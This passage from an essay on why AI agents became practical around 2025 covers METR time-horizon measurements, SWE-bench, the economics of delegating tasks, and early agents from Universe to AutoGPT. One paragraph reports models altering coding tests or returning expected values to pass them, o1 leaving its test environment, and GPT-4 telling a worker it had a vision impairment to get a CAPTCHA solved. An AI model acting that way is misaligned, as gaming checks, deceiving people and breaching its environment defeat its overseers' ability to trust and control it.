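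The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a more basic problem with METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. When he dropped that assumption, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, he found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder. The horizons of 2024 models rose through much of the range where difficulty hardly changes, so some of the acceleration since then probably comes from the way METR measures difficulty. The gains of 2025 are harder to explain this way because they were at horizons of one hour and above.

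*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested another weak point, the measurements of how long people take to complete each task. METR treats these times as exact, although people differ and some attempts fail. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The analysis could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the trend.

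On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By late 2026, then, the evidence for rapid gains was still strongest on tasks where a program could check the result.

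### Succeeding half the time

Most users want an agent that finishes the job nearly every time, and its 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to that.

If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, it would complete a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50 percent horizon. Its 80 percent horizon would then be log₂(1/0.8), or about 32 percent, of h. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50 percent horizon on the old suite was 289 minutes, that would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The gap is smaller for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, quotes METR's horizons for it as 137 minutes at 50 percent and 25 at 80 percent, where a constant failure rate would give 44. In the few months between the two models, the 50 percent horizon doubled, while the 80 percent horizon grew by two minutes.

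Part of this gap comes from METR's choice of curve. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitting procedure accounts for those failures by flattening the whole curve. When METR treated Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Doubling Opus 4.5's 27 minutes would still leave it at 54 minutes, well short of 93.

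A low success rate matters less when the agent's work is quick to check. Suppose a job would take a programmer T minutes, checking the agent's work takes c minutes, and the programmer redoes any failed job from the beginning. If the agent succeeds with probability s, delegating takes c + (1 − s)T minutes on average, so it saves time when c is less than s·T. For a one-hour job and a 50 percent success rate, checking has to take less than 30 minutes. At 80 percent, the limit is 48 minutes. If automatic tests can check the work in seconds, an agent that fails on half its jobs still saves the programmer almost half the time.

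Where an agent's work is hard to check, a mistake may go unnoticed, so the agent has to be far more reliable. In a January note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) says that some tasks need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. Extending METR's fitted curve suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about 22 seconds at that rate, while assuming a constant failure rate gives about 8 minutes, but neither figure has been measured. METR estimates that measuring even a 99 percent horizon would require around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

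Work inside AI companies also suggests that capability gains drove the change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. On four- to eight-hour tasks, they completed 35 percent, up from 13 percent. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code to serve models to users. By comparison, METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from a rival company, implies a success rate of roughly 70 percent on a three-hour task.

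In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts extrapolated from it, badly overstate how long a task AI can complete in real research. OpenAI's estimates still support the claim that capability rose, because they show success on its longer tasks more than doubling in seven months. But they also suggest that, at any given time, this capability was less useful in practice than a 50 percent horizon would imply.

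The reliability an agent needs depends on its task, so there was no single date on which models became good enough to be agents. Coding agents could become worth buying at a success rate that would be useless for paying invoices.

### SWE-bench, from 2 percent to retirement

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench in October 2023 to test whether models can resolve real issues from public software projects. The model has to change the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. The best model in their first results, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the issues.

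OpenAI later released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that people had screened, and companies began to compete on it. In the LessWrong thread with GPT-5's horizons, the commenter Aaron Staley put the best score at about 64 percent in April 2025 and 75 percent that August.

OpenAI gave up on the benchmark in February 2026. The company had audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4 percent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. In September the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

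These faults distort the scores in opposite directions. The audit implies that at least 82 problems, about 16 percent of the set, have faulty tests, which lower the score of a model that writes good code. Having seen a problem in training raises a model's score. Near the top of the scale, it is hard to tell whether a few extra points come from better programming or more memorization.

The early part of the rise is more informative, but the 1.96 and 75 percent scores come from different sets of problems and different software around the models. Claude 2 received a selection of files and produced an answer. Later models could usually open files, run code and try again, so part of the gain comes from this agent loop.

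Code that passes the tests may also fall short of professional standards. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), an unsigned summary of METR's research, reports that project maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench, either for poor code quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. If that proportion held for a model that scored 75 percent, maintainers would accept its changes for about 37 percent of the problems. That would still be a large improvement on 2023, and enough to make an agent worth trying for a programmer who reviews its changes anyway.

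### Acting as a way to get better answers

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful, and he considers this more important than the economic case.

Gwern offers a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it is a tool. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and that it plans far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. These are large assumptions for a company with a limited budget. Gwern concedes that such agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, and he calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

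His examples are more persuasive than the proof. One is about choosing which data to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a machine part fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it gets test results at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand of them, because most come from temperatures where the outcome was already obvious. If it can choose each temperature itself, every test halves the remaining range, and ten tests are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

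Another example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It began as a predictive model, trained on records of human games to guess the next move. It then played against itself, which by Gwern's account took it from professional to superhuman strength. Self-play let it explore positions that had never occurred in the human games, whereas more human records would mostly have resembled the ones it already had.

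But Gwern counts many things as actions, including attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to the relevant parts of its input, and the automatic tuning of training settings. GPT-3 uses attention and still only returns text. A developer could adopt both improvements and still have a tool, though a better one. The argument can explain agents only if it relies on actions outside the model, such as AlphaGo's moves in a game or an agent's searches and test runs.

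Reading files and running experiments improve a language model's answers. In the online shop example, the agent found the mistake because it could open the settings file. A customer who wanted to make every change personally would still have been better off with a system that had inspected the shop first, so developers had a reason to build the loop even for people who only wanted advice. That reason applies to reading files and running experiments in a sealed copy of the software, but not to letting an agent spend money or change the live shop, which would speed up the work without improving the advice.

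*If Anyone Builds It* makes the stronger claim that developers cannot get a docile tool merely by wanting one, because AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. It is at least plausible, as the page argues, that longer tasks demand more initiative, so a company that trains a model to complete them also trains it to act with less direction.

The site's examples of unwanted initiative are weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values directly or by altering the tests. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and GPT-4 told a worker it had a vision impairment so he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. In each case, the model took a route nobody intended, but people had already given it a goal and some means of acting. The examples therefore don't show that a model trained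 only to predict text would have become an agent unless somebody set it up as one.

One critic of Gwern's essay argues that a language model gets most of its ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text, and that the later training that turns it into a chatbot is a small addition. He put prediction's share of the computation at 99.9 percent for GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first ChatGPT. He accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, but expects very large predictive models to keep supplying most of the intelligence.

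A training stage's share of computation is a doubtful measure of its importance, since a short final stage can determine whether a model is useful for a given job. The figure also predates reasoning models, which developers trained with far more reinforcement learning. Still, the reply seriously weakens the idea that intelligence requires agency, because GPT-3.5 learned most of what it knew without acting in the world. If models acquire most of their ability this way, then progress in prediction made agents possible by making each step more reliable, and companies could have built only excellent tools instead.

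### Coming first is not the same as causing

Time horizons rose as companies released agents, but expected revenue could have funded both. Changing the model while keeping the loop roughly the same is a better test of cause than the order of events, and METR's work comes close to such a test. When METR moved the same tasks to different testing software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, multiplied the horizon by about 90. The loop matters, but most of the difference between an agent that fails and one that works came from the model. This is good evidence that capability gains made agents work, though it doesn't explain why anyone pursued those gains.

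The measurements may also partly reflect commercial choices. METR needs tasks that a program can score, and it notes that developers use such tasks extensively for reinforcement learning. Its horizons are therefore longest on the work that companies train models to do. On visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. This gap explains why coding agents became useful before agents that book holidays, even though many people wanted the latter. But it doesn't show whether coding was easier for models to learn or whether developers spent more money on teaching it.

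Agents may also have begun to drive capability gains by helping to build their successors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report from November 2026, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that development there, as measured by well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Even if it is right, the speedup came too late to explain the agents of 2024 and 2025.

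Capability was an independent cause in those years only if models would have become reliable enough to work as agents without anyone expecting to sell them as agents. That could have happened as a by-product of building better chatbots. ChatGPT gave companies a reason to improve their models from the end of 2022, and a model that makes fewer mistakes in conversation will probably make fewer in a loop as well. The faster doubling of time horizons since 2024 counts somewhat against this, because it came as developers began to train models to reason at length and use tools, which is expensive. Fithian's easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes explains some of the acceleration, but not the rise from one hour to five during 2025.

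## The case that neither would have sufficed alone

OpenAI's plan for 2025 gave two reasons for building an assistant that acts. It would create demand to pay for later models, and existing models had become smart enough to do the work. In the combined explanation, both were necessary. Reliability determines whether a customer saves money by handing a task to an agent, and expected revenue determines which agents companies build and sell. In *An Overview of Innovation*, Kline and Rosenberg similarly think that innovation in general requires both "adequate technical knowledge and excellent market judgment".

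Hardly anyone denies that commercial incentives and capability gains both mattered, so the explanation has to be more specific. A single customer's decision to use an agent shows how the two combine.

### When delegation pays

Suppose a human can do a task for h dollars. An attempt by an agent costs c, and checking the result costs k. If the attempt fails, someone spends r on undoing whatever the agent did, and the human still has to do the task. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating costs on average

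c + k + (1 − p)(h + r).

This is less than h, the cost of leaving the task to the human, when

p > (c + k + r) / (h + r).

With h = 100, c = 5, k = 15 and r = 40 dollars, the threshold is 60/140, or 43 percent. The table changes one cost at a time.

| Change | Success rate needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43% |
| The agent is free | 39% |
| Repairs cost nothing, because the agent works on a copy | 20% |
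| Repairs cost 200 dollars | 73% |
| Checking costs 60 dollars | 75% |

Giving an agent away lowers the success rate it needs to save the customer money by less than four percentage points. Making its work cheaper to check or undo lowers that rate much more. For some tasks, greater capability alone can't make an agent save money. If the attempt and the check together cost as much as having a human do the task, even an agent that never fails saves nothing as long as the customer checks its work.

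### Failures that nobody notices

The calculation assumes that the human always succeeds and that checking finds every failure. The second assumption matters more. Suppose the check finds only a share q of the failures, and each one it misses costs L dollars later. The threshold becomes

p > 1 − (h − c − k) / (q(h + r) + (1 − q)L).

With the original costs and a check that finds 80 percent of failures, the result depends heavily on L.

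| Cost of a missed failure | Success rate needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 29% |
| 140 dollars | 43% |
| 1,000 dollars | 74% |
| 10,000 dollars | 96% |

A more thorough check lowers the threshold only when missed failures are very expensive. If the check costs 60 dollars and finds 95 percent of failures, it raises the threshold to 81 percent when a missed failure costs 1,000 dollars. Even when a missed failure costs 10,000 dollars, the threshold falls only from 96 percent to about 94.

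A missed failure can do great harm to someone else without affecting the person who delegated the task. An employee who never hears about missed failures would gain by delegating at any success rate above 29 percent, while an employer who pays 1,000 dollars for each one would want a rate of at least 74 percent. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study this conflict in a more general model, where workers choose how much effort to put into checking. In their numerical illustration, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. When the worker delegates without checking, the worker loses 1.4 units of expected benefit but saves up to 5 units of effort, while the employer loses 2.6 units and saves at most 1.5. A worker can therefore make a choice that harms the employer without being biased or mistaken about the AI.

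Sales of agents are therefore an imperfect sign that delegation saves money. Some customers may be saving money, but others have not yet found their agents' mistakes.

### Why a small improvement can have a large effect

In both models, the average cost changes linearly with the share of tasks the customer delegates. For tasks of a given kind, the customer therefore minimizes cost by delegating none below the threshold and all above it. Huang and colleagues show that a tiny difference in someone's ability to check the work can also produce such a jump.

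On a hundred-step task, increasing accuracy per step from 99 to 99.2 percent is enough to raise the success rate from 37 to 45 percent, past the 43 percent threshold.

But at 45 percent the customer saves only about 3 dollars on a 100-dollar task, and few companies would reorganise their work for that. A market will change suddenly only if many customers have similar thresholds and reliability keeps rising after it passes them. If their costs differ widely, adoption will be gradual even when capability improves rapidly.

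The threshold also makes early improvements hard to fund. In the example, an improvement from 20 to 40 percent is worth nothing to customers because they still won't use the agent, while an improvement from 43 to 63 percent saves them about 28 dollars per task. Revenue from agents can't pay for the first improvement, so the money has to come from elsewhere, such as investors who expect the second improvement or customers paying for a chatbot. This is the strongest reason to think that capability gains needed commercial pressure, at least if the early gains were expensive.

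Agents should also succeed first where their work is easy to check. Software fits because it has automatic tests and programmers can restore the previous version of a file. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI employees and paid contractors, describes software as useful, economically important and "comparatively easy to verify". That ease of checking helped agents work in software and gave their developers a commercial reason to start there.

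Johnston and colleagues also argue that if capability alone determined adoption, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. But fewer than 1 percent of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3 percent of users on business plans and nearly all of OpenAI's staff. The staff pay nothing extra to use it, but that probably matters less than access to the relevant files, colleagues who share instructions and an established way of reviewing the results, because the price of an attempt has little effect on the threshold in the example above. The comparison is imperfect because these groups also bring different tasks, and the same model may be much more reliable on some than on others.

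### Wanting something is not yet demand

This calculation makes Mowery and Rosenberg's distinction between wants and demand easier to apply. Their 1979 paper, *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the studies that had convinced many economists that demand governs innovation. They found that the studies defined demand so broadly that it included other influences. They considered both supply and demand crucial, and objected to exclusive attention to one of them. According to Chidamber and Kon, Mowery and Rosenberg also worried that governments would use the studies to justify cutting basic research.

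A 1969 study by Myers and Marquis shows how a broad definition of demand can produce the conclusion that demand drives innovation. Chidamber and Kon report that market factors were the main reason for 45 percent of the successful innovations in the sample, manufacturing for 30 percent, and a technical opportunity for 21 percent. Myers and Marquis added the first two together, counting a factory's wish to make its existing product more cheaply as demand for something new, and concluded that three-quarters of the innovations were responses to demand.

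Project SAPPHO, another well-known study, compared successful innovations with failures and found that the successful firms paid more attention to users. But it paired innovations that competed for the same market. Chidamber and Kon point out that this may have screened out technology push, because a radically new invention often has no defined market yet. A study of the coding agents of 2025 could easily have the same problem. If it compared popular agents with unpopular ones built on similar models, it would probably find that the popular agents' developers understood programmers better. That would help explain why one product beat another, but not why any of them worked in 2025.

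In economics, demand is a curve that gives the quantity people will buy at each price. If a product gets cheaper and people buy more of it, they have moved along the curve, but the curve need not have changed. Capability gains can increase purchases of agents in the same way, by lowering the average cost of a task. In the original example, the task costs an average of 118 dollars with an agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time, and 48 dollars with one that succeeds 80 percent of the time. A customer who refuses the first agent and buys the second may want the same thing as before and be willing to pay the same amount for it.

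A shift in the curve would mean that customers were willing to pay more for the same reliability. That could have happened after many managers decided, because of ChatGPT, that language models were worth a budget. Showing it would require knowing what companies would have paid in 2021 and in 2025 for an agent that succeeded equally often. Rising sales aren't enough evidence, because the agents were also improving.

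Their test may be too strict for a product that doesn't exist yet. Teubal and Twiss (1979), in *On User Needs and Need Determination*, argue that an innovation comes before its market and demand curve, so it responds to needs that are more general and less defined. Nobody could have observed a demand curve for coding agents in 2020, and a company that built such an agent was betting that demand would appear later. Expected revenue is therefore a more plausible cause than demand in the economist's sense. It could also have shifted quickly, without any change in what customers wanted, if investors revised their estimates after seeing a model improve.

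Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*, kept the demand-pull model despite the criticism. In their version, demand for goods creates demand for better ways to make them, then for inventive work, and finally for scientific knowledge. They thought it was a mistake to argue over whether demand or knowledge has priority, because new knowledge can open up possibilities even if demand influences how much companies spend on research. The only study they found that tested both explanations together was Scherer's analysis of corporate patents. It explained why some industries invented more than others significantly better when it included a measure of the richness of each industry's technical knowledge. This modestly supports the combined explanation, though software was a small part of the economy Scherer studied.

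### Why the credit has no percentages

When two causes multiply each other's effects, the facts don't determine a split such as 60 percent capability and 40 percent commerce. The numbers in this table are invented and represent how much work people hand to agents in four possible worlds.

| | Weak commercial pressure | Strong commercial pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models of 2020 | 1 | 4 |
| Models of 2025 | 10 | 40 |

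Suppose the amount of work starts at 1 unit, better models multiply it by ten, and stronger commercial pressure multiplies it by four. Together they add 39 units. If the models improve first, they add 9 units and commercial pressure adds the other 30, so capability gets 23 percent of the credit. If commercial pressure comes first, it adds 3 units and the models add 36, so capability gets 92 percent. The split changes only because of the order, since both calculations use the same amounts of work for neither change, each change alone, and both together.

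If every number except the 40 had been zero, neither cause alone would have had any effect, and removing either would have eliminated the whole effect. Each cause's share would then be 0 percent if measured by adding it alone, or 100 percent if measured by removing it.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the classic illustration of this problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, a reprint of the 1974 original), an article on genes and environment. If two men lay bricks, he writes, it is fair to count each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

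The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can still produce a percentage. It averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could have arrived, which gives capability 58 percent in the table. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that a weighted version corresponds to the way American tort law can divide liability for a harm that several people caused. Courts need such a rule because somebody has to pay the damages. In a history of agents, the 58 percent would reflect the choice of rule as much as what happened.

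Scientists often avoid the problem by asking what explains the differences between cases, but Lewontin shows that the answer depends on which cases they compare. Among companies with access to the same model in 2026, capability would explain almost none of the variation in use, because it hardly varies. Within a single company with steady funding from 2020 to 2026, capability might explain nearly all of the change in use. The differences in Codex use are good evidence that capability alone is insufficient, but they can't show that it mattered less than the users' circumstances.

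*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) calls it widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case, though one may explain more of the variation in a population. The arrival of agents is also a single case, but one can still ask whether it would have happened by 2025 with weaker models, or with the same models and less money. In the invented table, either change would have prevented most of it. In reality, it is hard to change one cause while holding the other fixed, because revenue also pays for further training.

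### Researchers who wanted agents anyway

Some researchers were trying to build general agents well before there was a market for them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a year later it launched Universe, a project to train programs to use a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse, though it had no such agent to sell. This kind of ambition is distinct from both capability gains and commercial pressure, but it can lead researchers to pursue better capabilities and seek commercial funding.

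Adding a third cause makes percentages look even more arbitrary. The Shapley value gives two indispensable causes half the credit each. If research ambition was also indispensable, commerce's share falls to a third, though nothing about commerce has changed.

Rosenberg, quoted by Thirtle and Ruttan, proposed conditions for deciding whether the supply of knowledge has an independent influence. Science or technology must develop at least partly for reasons other than economic need. It must also affect the direction and timing of invention by making it cheaper to invent in some industries than in others. Universe meets the first condition quite well, since donors were funding OpenAI's research and no customer had asked for the project. Timing is harder, because people already wanted to build agents in 2016 and useful ones came years later.

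The case for independence weakened in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in it. The researchers could keep the same goal, but the scale at which they could now pursue it depended on investors who expected a return. Without that expectation, the researchers would still have had their ambition but not most of their computing power. Ambition therefore remained a separate motive after the investment, but it no longer explains the size of the effort by itself.

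Scientific ambition may explain why companies built general models that could use any tool. An investor who wanted only a quick return might have preferred a narrow product for one industry. Evidence for this would have to come from decisions where ambition and revenue conflicted, such as a company using scarce chips for research when it could have used them to serve paying customers. A project that promised both a scientific advance and a large market is weak evidence, because people with either motive would have approved it.

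Money also has more influence on some stages of invention than on others. Thirtle and Ruttan describe the historian Usher's theory that major inventions combine many smaller ones, each of which requires an insight. Spending can bring the necessary people and materials together beforehand and pay for the long revision afterwards, but it cannot guarantee the insight. For agents, investors could buy computers and years of training runs, but the choice of what to try still depended on researchers' ideas and interests.

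The American government had the same difficulty finding out what had motivated useful research. A Defense Department study called Hindsight examined the research behind 20 weapons systems and attributed most of it to military need rather than disinterested inquiry. Thirtle and Ruttan report that later studies for the National Science Foundation looked further back than Hindsight's 20 years and found a much larger role for science. Each agency got a result that favoured the kind of research it funded. Looking further back increased the role found for science, as it did with corn syrup, so the years before Microsoft's investment are a better place to look for ambition acting on its own.

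## Early attempts to build agents, 2016 to 2023

OpenAI launched Universe in December 2016 because its researchers wanted to build agents, though there was no market for them. Over the next seven years, hobbyists, academics, start-ups and OpenAI kept trying to build agents that could use a computer. Most of their agents impressed people in demonstrations but failed in ordinary use.

### Universe and the web page

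OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) gave programs about a thousand environments, mostly small browser games, in which to practise using a computer. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its past experience to quickly master unfamiliar tasks, and said this would be a major step towards general intelligence.

OpenAI built Universe for research. Its first commercial product came three and a half years later, in June 2020, according to *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020). But people at OpenAI were already thinking about competition in 2016. In *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI, Clark (2016) took the time he and his colleagues had spent on Universe as a sign that AI's "new strategic battleground" was environments and computation rather than fixed datasets.

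Some of the project's goals were similar to those advertised for agents in 2025. OpenAI hoped that its agents would one day manage a user's email and calendar or look up things they did not know. In one environment, the agent received the details of a flight and had to search for it on a recorded copy of a travel site. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) developed this part of the project in *World of Bits*. They paid crowdworkers to write tasks as questions and demonstrate the answers on real websites, then saved the web traffic so that agents could practise on a copy that never changed.

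Agents did much better in games than on web pages. One agent learned the video game Pong in an hour and scored 17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing at the same high speed scored −11. In the browser, OpenAI's agents were mostly still learning to use buttons, lists and sliders. On some browser tasks, agents struggled to find any successful sequence of actions through reinforcement learning, but they could learn those tasks by copying human demonstrations. OpenAI later abandoned Universe for a library of old video games.

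Karpathy, who worked on the web-page agents, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the project came "way too early" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He explained that an agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model, which has already learned useful representations of the world by predicting text.

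An agent clicking at random in OpenAI's Universe could take a very long time to earn a reward. Universe's screens measured 1,024 by 768 pixels. Suppose a task takes five clicks in the right order, each on a button of 100 by 30 pixels, and the reward comes only at the end. A random click hits the right button about once in 262 tries, so five random clicks succeed about once in 1.2 trillion attempts. OpenAI designed Universe to run 20 environments at 60 frames a second. At one click per frame, the first success would take roughly 160 years on average.

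A model trained on many web pages and instructions has some ability to predict that clicking "Search" comes after entering the dates, so its early attempts sometimes succeed. Training can then reinforce the actions that worked.

Researchers at the time described the same obstacle that Karpathy identified in hindsight. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* that learning stagnates when an agent cannot discover a successful sequence of actions, and that a single mistake can ruin a whole flight booking. In *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019), however, an agent trained without human demonstrations completed several difficult World of Bits tasks every time, including forms with up to 100 elements. Its training relied on smaller, artificial instructions, which made rewards easier to find. Reinforcement learning could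 therefore master a limited set of pages before language models arrived, but it was far from being able to use any website a customer might name.

With more money, OpenAI could have made more attempts and paid for many more demonstrations. A rich enough company might have been able to build useful web agents for a few sites in 2017, but Universe suggests that a general one needed something researchers did not yet have.

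### GPT-3 at the command line

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which let other people's programs send text to the model and receive its continuation. OpenAI (2020) described commercial products as one way to secure enough funding. The API was a "text in, text out" interface, so anyone who wanted an agent had to build the other parts themselves.

*GPT-3 demos*, a summer 2020 issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed, lists translating plain English into terminal commands among the early uses of GPT-3. By April 2021, members of the forum MetaFilter were joking about a tool that did this and had an option called "live-dangerously", in the thread *~> how about a nice game of chess*.

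In August 2020, *Building AGI Using Language Models* (Gao, 2020) proposed a fuller design. A language model would receive a goal, list possible actions, and estimate how much each sequence of actions would achieve. A search procedure would choose among them. The model would then break the chosen action into smaller goals, turn those into code or keystrokes, and summarise the results in text as a memory. This design had most of the features that made AutoGPT famous almost three years later. Gao called it a thought experiment because GPT-3 was not good enough at predicting what would happen in the world, and he expected that only better models could make it practical.

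In June 2021 the developer Sharif Shameem (2021) gave GPT-3 control of Chrome and told it to buy a pair of AirPods. A web page was too long for a single prompt, so he split it into pieces, had GPT-3 propose an action for each piece, and used another prompt to pick the best proposal. The agent reached the right product page on Walmart's site but then got sidetracked by its privacy policy.

Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, published a similar program in September 2022. It sends GPT-3 a text version of the page so that the user can steer the browser by chatting (Willison, 2022, *nat/natbot*). Friedman (2022) called it "quite flakey" and "just a toy". One user reported that Walmart blocked it as a bot within about five seconds, which a better model would not necessarily prevent.

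Programs that ran commands written by a model had mixed results. *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (Mandis, 2022) describes a tool that answered questions about the user's own machine. The tool ran whatever script GPT-3 wrote, and GPT-3 then used the output to answer the question. Each answer involved only one action and one result, and Mandis found that the tool worked remarkably well for some questions.

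*Giving ChatGPT access to a real terminal* describes a hobby project whose scaffold gave ChatGPT the feedback an agent needs, returning every command's output and errors so that it could correct itself. On longer tasks, ChatGPT made poor use of this feedback. It rarely tried another command after a failure, and sometimes invented the terminal's output instead of waiting for it.

People tried to build agents for different reasons, and few expected to make money. OpenAI's rules may have discouraged some commercial attempts, since the company reviewed applications before launch and listed keeping a human in the loop as one constraint that could make them safer. Those rules would not explain why private experiments, which needed no review, worked so badly.

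### WebGPT, ACT-1 and ReAct

Researchers could also train a model to act instead of relying on a prompt. OpenAI's WebGPT, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues presented in December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, follow links, scroll and save quotations before answering a question. OpenAI trained it first on demonstrations by people doing the same task in the same text-based browser, then on people's judgments of which of two answers was better. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time.

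WebGPT succeeded, but on a narrow task, since its actions only gathered information. It is a good example of Gwern's argument that acting improves answers, because the researchers wanted more accurate answers with sources a reader could check, and had to build part of an agent to get them.

Adept, a start-up whose founders had worked at OpenAI and Google, wanted to sell an agent for office work. In September 2022 it demonstrated ACT-1, a model trained to operate software through a web browser. In the demonstrations, a user typed a sentence and ACT-1 searched for a house on a property site or entered a sales contact in Salesforce by clicking and typing on the page. Adept had raised $65 million in April 2022 and raised another $350 million in March 2023. ACT-1 stayed behind a waiting list and never became widely used. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's co-founders and part of its staff.

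In October 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published ReAct, whose main results required no special training. They gave a large language model one or a few worked examples that alternated written reasoning with actions, such as "I need to find a lamp" followed by a command to go to the desk. The model continued the pattern, and a program inserted the result of each action.

ReAct offers a fairly direct check on Karpathy's explanation. The researchers gave a model that had mostly learned to predict text a couple of examples to follow, then tested it on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Others had trained systems specifically for these environments, using imitation or reinforcement learning on thousands of practice tasks. ReAct beat those systems by 34 percentage points in the game and 10 in the shop.

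But acting did not always help. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, Google's PaLM got 27.4 percent right when it used ReAct to look things up and 29.4 percent right when it reasoned from memory. The model often searched badly, so looking up a fact sometimes helped less than relying on what it already knew. A combination of the two methods reached 35.1 percent.

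### Plugins for ChatGPT

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, nine days after GPT-4. A company wrote a description of its service for the model, and ChatGPT decided during a conversation when to call the service. The first partners included Expedia for travel, Instacart for groceries and OpenTable for restaurant bookings. OpenAI itself added a web browser and a tool for running code.

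The commercial motive for plugins was plain, and ChatGPT already had a very large number of users, but most plugins failed to attract them. Raza Habib, the head of a software company, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that May and reported that, judging by usage, people did not seem to want plugins other than browsing. Altman thought many companies that had asked to have their applications inside ChatGPT really wanted ChatGPT inside their applications. OpenAI closed the plugins in spring 2024.

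Unreliable models can explain only part of the weak demand for plugins. Holidaymakers who want to compare hotels before booking may find a conversation less useful than a page of photographs and prices. The plugins show that a seller and its partners can easily misjudge demand, even when there are few obstacles to a sale.

### How AutoGPT worked

A week after the plugins, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT as free software. BabyAGI, a similar program by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, appeared at about the same time. Neither man needed a company or a research laboratory to build an agent. According to the blogger thezvi's corrected account in *On AutoGPT*, Nakajima had the idea for BabyAGI and got GPT-4 to write the code.

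A Tom's Hardware review from that spring describes AutoGPT's loop as it worked on a three-page website for an invented web-design company.

1. The user gives the agent a name, a role and a list of goals. The reviewer listed the three pages and added "stop" as a goal, in case the program never finished.
2. AutoGPT sends the goals, along with notes on earlier steps, to GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5. The model returns its reasoning, a plan, some criticism of its own work and the next command.
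3. AutoGPT asks for permission. The user can approve one step at a time or, say, the next hundred.
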